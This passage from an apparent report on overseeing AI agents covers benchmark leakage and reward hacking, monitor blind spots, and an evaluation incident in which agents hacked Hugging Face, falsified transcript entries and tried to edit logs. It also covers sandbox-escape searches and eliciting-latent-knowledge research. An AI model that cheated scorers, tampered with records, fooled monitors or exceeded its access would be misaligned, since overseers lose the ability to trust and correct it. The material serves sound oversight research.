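A model may pass such a task by a lucky guess, or because it saw the original fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's chain of thought drew on release notes that described the later change. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models' memory by giving them only a problem's identifier and a few fragments of its description. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the problems, and could recall details of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

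The answer can also be in the agent's workspace. Software projects keep a history of their changes, and some benchmarks did not remove the changes made after the fault, including the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared SWE-Bench Pro scores with and without this later history. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.32 points.

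*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) made the same comparison for eight models on 300 tasks in several programming languages. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points after the clean-up, and no model's score rose. The set-up code had removed later history from Python projects but not from the others, so someone who inspected only a Python task could reasonably have thought the benchmark was clean.

Programmers routinely read a project's history, so an agent can come across the fix without trying to cheat. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that deliberately searched the history for the original fix and followed it almost line for line. This happened in a special version of the benchmark that kept the history. The normal version replaces it with a new history containing only the faulty code.

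### How far agents and scorers can go wrong

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how high an agent could score on benchmarks without doing any of the work. Its program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark for flaws that make this possible. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. This doesn't show that published scores came from such methods, though the paper cites a coding model that had copied roughly a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from project history.

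On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated rounds of auditing and repair cut the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. But BenchJack also checked the repairs, so any weakness it can't find would remain.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass coding tasks illegitimately by making the tasks impossible. Its tests contradict the written instructions, which agents are told to follow, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected result was changed in each SWE-bench task, and 54% of the time when each task had two contradictory tests. On a set of simpler, single-file problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

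The wording of the prompt also affected cheating. On single-file problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain if a test was faulty. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a cheating rate measured under one prompt will hold under another.

### Testing the task and the scorer

An overseer can use three test submissions with known correct verdicts to find many of these faults before giving a task to a real agent.

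| Submission | Correct verdict | If the scorer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution | Pass | The task or scorer rejects correct work |
| An agent that does nothing | Fail | The scorer gives credit for no work |
| A deliberately wrong answer | Fail | The scorer checks too little |

Zhong and colleagues used a version of this check on their own tasks. The tasks were meant to be impossible, so both the original fix and an empty submission should have failed. They discarded 8.8% of the tasks with one changed result and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests because one of these submissions passed.

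A reference solution proves that at least one answer can pass, but the scorer may still reject other good answers. For example, one SWE-bench test requires a function name that the task description never mentions, and the original fix passes only because its programmer chose that name. Somebody who has seen only the task description should therefore write a second solution, which may also reveal that the description leaves out something essential.

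A wrong answer used to test the scoring should be plausible. KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-card programs, tested each program on different numbers but always with the same data shape and layout. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Submitting a wrong program that worked only for that shape would have exposed the problem.

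When a reference solution is too hard to produce, as for many ExploitGym tasks, the overseer can mark the task as unproven and report its results separately. An unproven task has the advantage that there is no complete answer for a model to find or memorise, but it is a poor choice for training or for a long run with few limits.

The overseer should then try the tasks with a few real agents and read some of the runs, including ones that passed, because people are less likely to investigate passes than failures. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that agents always fail and for odd patterns, such as success only on the hard tasks, which may point to a shortcut.

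AI monitors can help read the runs, but they miss many cases of cheating. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, they caught 86–89% of cheating runs on the single-file problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Some agents gave a plausible reason for breaking the instructions, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted it. A person should also read a sample of the runs that the monitor cleared.

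A second scorer can catch shortcuts that leave little trace in the run. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives each task one scorer that the agent can see and another in a separate container. The second scorer recalculates the result on data the agent can't reach. If the visible score is much higher than the hidden one, the overseer has a reason to read that run. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) also scores agents on hidden data and has an AI auditor inspect every run. It added these protections after a pilot study exposed shortcuts.

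### Giving the agent a way to report a broken task

The overseer can also tell agents how to report a task that they believe is broken. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit a set phrase asking for human help, which ended the run. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell relatively little.

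Training also has to reward honest reports that a task can't be solved. If such a report scores 0 and a workaround scores 1, the agent will still learn the workaround. But if every report is rewarded, the agent may learn to report any task that looks difficult. One solution would be to include some tasks that the overseer knows are broken and reward a report only if it correctly identifies the fault. This would also solve τ-bench's problem, since an agent that does nothing can't explain why a ticket is non-refundable.

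### Correcting a score

Suppose an agent passes 110 of 200 tasks, for a score of 55%. An audit finds that 40 of the tasks have no legitimate solution. The agent passed 10 of these using workarounds and failed the other 30. It passed 100 of the 160 solvable tasks, but it used leaked answers for 20 of those 100.

| Correction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110/200 | 55% |
| Remove the impossible tasks only | 100/160 | 62.5% |
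| Disallow workarounds and leaked answers only | 80/200 | 40% |
| Make both corrections | 80/160 | 50% |

The original score is only five points too high because the errors partly cancel out, which might not happen for another agent. If a second agent also passed 110 tasks, but all of them were sound and it solved them honestly, its corrected score would be 110/160, or about 69%, even though both agents had the same original score.

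The first agent's 50% is a lower bound, because it counts all 20 passes with a leaked answer as failures. The agent might have solved some of those tasks without help. If it could have solved all of them, its score would be 62.5%, so from the audit alone we can only tell that its score without leaked answers would be between 50% and 62.5%.

The overseer can narrow the range by removing the leaked answers and running the tasks again. In the SWE-Bench Pro comparison in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, how often a model opened the original fix did not match how much its score fell when the fixes were removed. GPT-5.4 opened the fix in 5.33% of the tasks, but its score fell by only 3.32 points. Apparently it could have solved some of those tasks without the fix, or had failed some despite seeing it. Opus 4.6 opened the fix in 4.67% of the tasks and lost 6.87 points, so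 counting the times it looked would have understated the effect. It may have found the answers in other ways, and some of the difference could be chance.

### When an unforeseen solution is legitimate

These corrections assume that the overseer can tell an unwanted shortcut from a good idea. This is sometimes difficult, as with the airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found for its customer. OpenAI likewise says that, in training, finding an efficient shortcut can be what an intelligent agent should do. An overseer who gives a failing score to every unexpected method will underrate inventive agents and may train them to be less useful.

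Whether an unforeseen solution counts depends on what the score is for. In ExploitGym, agents often found a more powerful flaw near the specified one and used that instead. Sometimes they decided the specified flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important sign of capability but leave it out of their main score, because they want to compare agents on the same flaw and help defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is.

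GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags through flaws other than the specified ones. These flags should count when measuring how much software the model can break into, but not when measuring whether it can exploit a given flaw, so it makes sense to publish totals with and without them. Neither total should include flags that an agent worked out without attacking its target.

An agent can also show the intended skill where it has no permission to use it. Breaking into Hugging Face took hacking ability, and an overseer may want to record that as evidence of what the agents can do. But if the scorer rewards break-ins, training will encourage more of them. The overseer can avoid this by recording the agent's skill separately from whether the agent stayed within its limits.

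The overseer should settle these rules before the run, as with the entries in the assumption register. Some cases will still need human judgment, and people won't always be able to decide them. When two experts checked the ExploitGym judges, they set aside one of the 59 runs because neither could tell whether the agent had used the intended flaw.

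## Checking the records of what the agent did

During OpenAI's July evaluation, one agent found messages on the shared board that it had sent but did not remember. Its container had reset, which erased recent entries from its transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. The messages survived because another system stored them. Anyone who had only the transcript would have concluded that the agent never sent them.

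A transcript of a run can be incomplete or false. Even an accurate transcript can mislead an overseer if it is too long for a person to read and an automated reviewer misreads it.

### Reports, tool results and outside records

A transcript contains what the agent reported and what its tools returned. In the earlier flight example, these are the booking message and a confirmation page. The airline's database is a record that doesn't depend on the transcript.

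| Evidence | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and messages | The agent | The agent may be mistaken, leave things out or lie |
| Tool results | Software that the agent calls | The software may return too little, or the agent may have interfered with it |
| Outside records | A system that the agent can't change | The record may not show which agent acted, or why |

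Hugging Face's log, for example, recorded the July intrusion in detail but didn't show whose agents were responsible.

The overseer also has to check that the agent couldn't change an outside record. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the service that stored it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to delete or edit messages earlier that month, but saw no attempt succeed. They think the copy is probably sound but can't be sure, partly because they had no transcripts from 19 July, when deleting messages would have been easiest.

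### What the OpenAI transcripts left out

OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of the flaws that agents had used. To find out how much this set covered, Wijk and colleagues picked random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace only 25% to agents in the set. Allowing for agents that this test had missed, the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

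OpenAI then used a simpler rule and collected that week's ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that had sent 93 of them and the likely author of six more, so the new set included nearly all the agents involved.

The record didn't include everything those agents did. Resets had removed some entries, and some transcripts ended too early. One agent's background program was still posting messages about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped. The investigators estimate that they captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time.

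They could measure these gaps only because they had the board as a separate record. Rereading the transcripts would not have revealed what was missing.

### False entries in the transcripts

Some agents also falsified parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed several cases the investigators already knew about. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. They can't rule out larger or subtler falsification, which would be harder to detect, but if it had happened, they would have expected to find some cases of intermediate severity.

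OpenAI states in its technical report from the same day that none of the attempts it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". OpenAI had received a draft of the investigators' report a week earlier, so it presumably knew about the false results.

The two statements describe the same kind of conduct but may concern different records. Agents could reach some log files inside their own containers and often edited them. These edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, which a different mechanism recorded. If OpenAI's graders and monitors use records that the agents never affected, both statements are true. But the 96 cases were in the investigators' own transcripts, so OpenAI's statement can't apply to those transcripts in the ordinary sense of "affected".

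OpenAI's ExploitGym grader checked only the flag, not the transcripts. The statement doesn't identify the monitors' logs, so it is less clear what the monitors read. If they read the same transcripts as the investigators, the two accounts conflict, unless OpenAI meant only that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it. The investigators also found no successful change of that kind. But an unchanged entry can still be wrong if the result was false when the system stored it. OpenAI could settle the question by naming the logs and checking whether the 96 cases appear in them.

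### Automated reviewers and their errors

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, which OpenAI supplied free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although they used some of it to analyse the board.

GPT-5.6 Sol searched the full set twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. For each relevant entry, the model wrote an explanation and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. More AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others. Their reports ran to well over a thousand pages, so people could check only selected passages.

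One of these reviewers reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another summarised a case in which an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators ordered a second review, the new reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the behaviour. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

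They also couldn't rule out that the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, was deceiving them, since it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no specific case of it lying. Using a model from another developer for some of the reviews would have reduced this risk.

The results also depended heavily on how the investigators defined the behaviour. A search with a narrow definition found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, whereas earlier searches with looser criteria had found about 50%. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. Anthropic, which used AI graders in its own investigation, advises more caution about absolute rates than about comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

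Tests with known answers give a better idea of how much reviewers miss. The ImpossibleBench monitors missed at least a third of the cheating runs on realistic coding tasks. The better of the two ExploitGym judges made no errors on 58 runs, but a judge that was wrong 5% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of judging all 58 correctly. Neither result can safely be applied to a search for a different behaviour in much longer transcripts.

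### Anthropic's searches for missed incidents

Anthropic began looking for incidents in its own evaluations on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic reports that it had identified three incidents by the next day.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence had been in storage for about seven months.

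Anthropic chose which runs to search based on its beliefs about which ones could have had internet access. But the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which runs had that access. If everyone believes a run had no internet access, nobody checks its transcript for signs of it, and the mistake goes undetected.

A search of the records finds an incident only if it covers the run where the incident happened and the reviewer recognises it. If the search covers runs containing 75% of the incidents and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, it will find about 68% of all incidents. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 75%, so finding more than that requires a wider search.

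Anthropic did this when it later scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed such signs and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

This is much stronger evidence than the first search, but it still depends on connected runs leaving a visible sign in their transcripts and on Claude recognising an incident when it reads one. Finding the four known incidents is a weak test of this. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, if each were equally hard to spot. Anthropic also knew about all four before it started the scan, and they all came from evaluations built by the same partner, so incidents elsewhere might look different.

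METR (2026) also searched its own evaluations and reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed update. To judge a result like this, readers need to know which runs the scan covered and how often it would have caught a real case.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only did an automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since tested several monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents.

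| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitors for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Filters against hacking | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged during the attack | Flagged after the model described the harm |

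The live monitors look for attempts to probe or leave the sandbox and for unexpected internet access, and they can stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic built them after discovering the three incidents, so detecting those incidents is only a minimum requirement. The monitors still need testing on cases their designers haven't seen.

The anti-hacking filters that Anthropic uses in its public products blocked all three runs almost immediately, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would therefore have blocked the legitimate part too. When Anthropic tested the filters on the models' actions alone, the filters flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. These filters are useful for stopping customers from hacking, but an evaluator can't use them to detect when an authorised hacking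 test has gone beyond its limits.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product, checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. It did badly on the research model's run, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary exercise and Anthropic had instructed auto mode not to block what such exercises are meant to involve. It may have made the same mistake as the evaluators, treating whatever looked like part of the exercise as part of it.

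The offline monitor reads transcripts after the event. Anthropic uses it mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage, but also to look for unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged almost nothing in the Mythos 5 transcript because the model's chain of thought described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this and treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. It had given the agent's account more weight than the evidence of a problem in the rest of the transcript.

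Monitors should still sometimes read the reasoning. In the research model's run, the offline monitor probably wouldn't have flagged anything if the model hadn't noticed the harm and described it. A sensible approach is to run the monitor on each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person review any run where the results differ. This takes more work, but it would probably have brought the Mythos 5 run to someone's attention.

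Agents' reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic discovered this spring that it had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic tries to avoid such training because a model could learn to hide its real reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents' reasoning was highly explicit about deceiving the scorer, but an overseer shouldn't count on future agents' reasoning being as explicit.

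### How to check the records

Before the run, the overseer needs to set up independent records, such as logs from the network gateway and every shared service. These should be stored where the agent can't reach them, with each entry labelled by the run that caused it. Somebody also has to read them. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed their network logs more thoroughly, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

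To measure how much the reviewers miss, the overseer can add transcripts with known violations to the real ones without telling the reviewers which they are. Some should be labelled as coming from sealed runs, to check whether the search covers those. Others should have missing entries, or reasoning that explains the violation away as part of a simulation. If the reviewers find 40 of 50 planted cases, their detection rate is about 80%, although with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If the same search finds eight real incidents, the best estimate of the true total is ten. This works only if the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones, so the overseer should base them on past incidents and make some subtler.

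People should also read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the automated reviewers cleared. A random sample is useful for finding common errors but not rare ones. As with the 300 failed escape attempts, finding no incidents in 300 cleared transcripts can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would be 92,000 incidents in a set of 9.2 million. People should therefore spend most of their reading time on transcripts where an incident is more likely, such as those from runs with unexplained network traffic. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so it makes sense to have a second person check a serious flag before anyone dismisses it.

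Finally, the overseer can compare the records with each other. Every connection in the network log should match an action in a transcript. If one doesn't, the transcript may be missing entries, or a background program may still be running. Every outside effect the agent reports should have left a trace in an outside system. If there is no trace, the tool result may be false, or the outside log may not cover that kind of event. The comparison is much easier if both records have accurate times, so the overseer should check before the run that the transcript will include a time for every action.

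## Asking the AI about what the overseer cannot see

Comparing records doesn't help if none of them captured the fact that matters. For example, when an agent suppresses the error message from a failed installation, there may be no second log to compare with the one missing the error. But the agent ran the command, so the overseer could ask it whether the installation worked.

But the overseer can't check the answer, and an AI that earns reward for convincing answers may learn to be convincing whether or not it is right. The problem of getting an AI to report what it knows in this situation is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation.

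### The diamond, the camera and the reporter

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos.

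Some of these actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but leave the camera showing a picture of it. The video looks the same either way, so people approve of both, much as OpenAI's evaluators approved of the robot hand that only appeared to be holding an object. But the predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast what a tampered camera will show, so in that sense it has information that the people watching don't.

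The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. For instance, they could train it while a weak AI runs the vault, since people can follow everything that AI does, and hope that the reporter still answers correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

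Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
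| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after clumsy, visible tampering | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | Safe | Gone | Safe |

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when tampering is undetectable. Developers can't knowingly include such cases in training, because they would label them "safe". Including them by accident makes things worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and tampering fools them in ten. The human simulator's answers match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator's match only 990, so training favours the simulator.

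Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove formal versions of both points. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI considers most probable. Their theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which score as well as possible however their circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI could learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the process may produce a simulator if the evaluator would be wrong in some other situation and the training does not favor one robustly capable agent over another.

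This second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that training can go wrong but not how often it will. Training might still avoid the problem by examining an AI's internal workings or favouring simpler ones, since it can then select one agent over another even when both behave identically. ARC concentrated on methods of this kind.

### Two networks of concepts

To study when translation is hard, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network whose nodes stand for facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. Given some of the facts, such as what the camera shows, one can calculate how probable the others are.

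The human's network might have a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator has to find the diamond among those points and work out which of the human's values matches its location. A human simulator copies only the video and the actions into the human's network and does all its reasoning there.

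Translation is easy in this example because both networks represent locations, but it could be much harder if the predictor represents the world as atoms and the human thinks of it as solid objects. The report's main concern is messier differences, which it calls ontology mismatches, where the predictor's concepts don't correspond neatly to anything a person would recognise.

The basic problem can arise even when the AI and the evaluator use the same variables, since Friedl and colleagues get their results under that assumption. But a mismatch between the two sets of variables can make an honest reporter more complicated or slower than a dishonest one, which undermines many of the proposed remedies.

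### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy with a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it produces a bad reporter. One such world, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method.

The builder might begin by penalising complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. The breaker replies that the human model has a fixed size but the predictor can keep growing. Suppose the human model takes a million numbers to describe and the translation takes 100,000, so the penalty favours the translator. If a bigger predictor with stranger concepts raises the translation to ten million numbers, the penalty favours the simulator instead.

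Penalising computation time has a similar weakness. A direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but if the predictor's network has 10 trillion nodes, even looking up the answer may be slow. The simulator might then be faster if the training questions require little reasoning. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the others, because somebody may be able to design questions that force a simulator to do a lot of work.

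The developers could also reward consistency. For example, they could compare two nearly identical thefts, one with visible tampering and one with the tampering just out of sight. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people can see it looks suspicious. However, a reporter could learn to give whatever answers would pass all the checks people can make. The effort this takes depends mainly on how good the checks are, not on the size of the predictor, so for a large predictor it could again be easier than translating. The report calls this argument "very far from watertight".

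The developers could also use AI assistants to improve their own understanding. If people understood everything the predictor has learned about the vault, they would label every case correctly, and a reporter that simulated them would do no harm. This approach could fail if training a neural network takes far fewer resources to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow. The report compares an AI that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why, which might cost far more to train. With a limited budget, the predictor could still model some kinds of tampering that the assisted humans don't understand, and a reporter that simulates those humans would fail to report them.

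Even keeping independent records, as advised earlier, fails in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are worth having, but they don't want safety to depend on installing them faster than an AI learns to fool them. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asks entrants to assume that after some kinds of tampering, no further test would reveal anything wrong. This assumption is reasonable for a worst-case theory, but it gives little indication of whether a present-day agent could falsify a network log it can't reach.

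### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for solving ELK in early 2022, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK, as long as it survived all the counterexamples ARC had already published. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. It was surprised by the quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches that it had also considered.

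One popular idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI, usually one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. A human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, so its answers should be less useful. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. If the developers prevented that, it could hide the information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

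Another entry penalised reporters for changing their answers abruptly. For example, a thief might put a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the picture goes up between two frames of the video. The thief's method has hardly changed, but a human simulator suddenly switches from "gone" to "safe". ARC objected that the predictor's internal state might not change smoothly either. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while barely changing its text.

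ARC found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. In April 2022, after about nine months of work, Xu thought ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found a fundamental obstacle, and put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, 2022).

### Whether the worst case matters

These counterexamples may never come up, a possibility ARC accepted from the start. The breaker can invent a predictor with concepts as strange as the argument requires, but a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may well have learned human concepts. *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* proposes that the things people recognise as "things" are natural abstractions, so researchers could look for the same abstractions inside a predictor.

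*Core assumptions of ELK* identifies a tension in the problem. The breaker can make the predictor arbitrarily alien, but the predictor must also know about the diamond, and that knowledge must be useful to it. If so, the predictor presumably already has something close to the concept of a diamond. That concept could still be spread across the predictor in a form that nobody can find, so the argument makes the worst case less likely but doesn't rule it out.

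Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because they fear that a method could work on human-level AI and then fail before anybody has time to replace it. This is a good reason to do the research, but not for overseers to reject a method that works on their current models, as long as they keep checking that it does.

Other critics think ELK is too optimistic. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also quoted by Astral Codex Ten, thinks an AI's abilities could improve very suddenly. A reporter that had worked well until then might be unable to interpret the AI's new concepts. If the reporter improved just as suddenly, its developers would also have to find a way to keep it honest.

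### Tampered measurements and "quirky" models

Experiments can test whether existing models contain knowledge they don't report, and how much of it researchers can recover, though they can't settle what a future AI will do. Two early attempts date from 2023.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of examples in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something good happened. In one, short programs add objects to a vault and remove them, and three checks test for signs of a diamond. Another contains programs with test cases. A function that is supposed to add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

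Each set has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes all pass although the outcome is bad (a fake success). A detection method can use the measurements from both parts but has no labels showing which untrusted successes are fake. For the vault, the training data had 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake successes.

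One of the better methods trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed with each other. Such disagreement suggests that something had interfered with the measurements. The researchers then checked whether the probe also reacted to fake successes, where all the measurements agreed. The probe beat simple methods on three of the four sets, but it was still far from perfect on the generated stories.

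None of the new methods helped much on the set of programs with test cases, which is the closest to ordinary work. The researchers think this is mainly because the models were bad at judging whether the programs were correct, even when trained on the right answers. The models may not have had the knowledge that the methods were meant to elicit.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". For example, when the prompt contains "Bob", a model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained each of eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 quirky models.

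They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This reproduces the ambiguity in the vault. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. On Bob's questions, probes on the models' middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer.

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the hard questions, probes trained to follow Bob's errors averaged 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts averaged 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of this gap, for a score of about 0.79. When training was not restricted to easy questions, it recovered 89%. A separate method, which detects unusual internal activity, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score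 of 0.95, without using any examples of Bob's errors.

These results are evidence against the idea that a probe trained on easy cases will inevitably learn to predict the model's output. However, each quirky model was trained to give correct answers for Alice, so training favored keeping those answers available inside the model. A model rewarded only for telling people what they believe might not represent the truth in a form that a probe could find as easily.

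### Reading a model's internal states

A probe gives a score for one question chosen in advance. Later methods produce answers in ordinary language, so an overseer can ask new questions.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Each of these oracles starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The roughly one million training examples included questions such as whether a statement is true or what words came just before a given set of activations.

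They tested the oracles on models with secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had trained some of these models, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for instance, gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word without saying it.

The oracles identified the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that read internal states. On a task where the secret was a hidden instruction, they scored 59% against 52%. They matched or beat the best competing method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks. An overseer who relied on the oracle for the secret word would still be wrong about four times out of five.

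Cywiński and colleagues found that their most effective methods needed only a model's input and output text, not its internal states. An overseer who can't read a model's activations can therefore still learn something by questioning it in different ways.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out a problem with evaluating oracles. An oracle might reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, without learning anything else about the model's internal state. Such an oracle would be little more useful than a second person reading the transcript. The secret word is a better test than most because it isn't in the text, so an oracle can't find it just by reconstructing the text.

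*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. The researchers train two language models together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. They report in an online summary that AI investigators with this tool did better than the alternatives at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

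This closely resembles the popular prize entry in which a second AI reconstructs the predictor's state, so it faces ARC's objection that a description can be good for rebuilding an activation without being true. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the research, notes that descriptions sometimes contain false claims. It also reports that editing a description and feeding the change back into the model altered the model's output in specific examples. This is evidence that some descriptions capture something the model uses, but it doesn't establish that any particular sentence is right. The commentary therefore recommends checking recurring themes independently before treating them as findings.

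The commentary also warns against rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions of their internal states. A model could then learn to produce internal states that merely look harmless when described, and the overseer would again be judging the model by appearances.

### Training models to disclose misconduct

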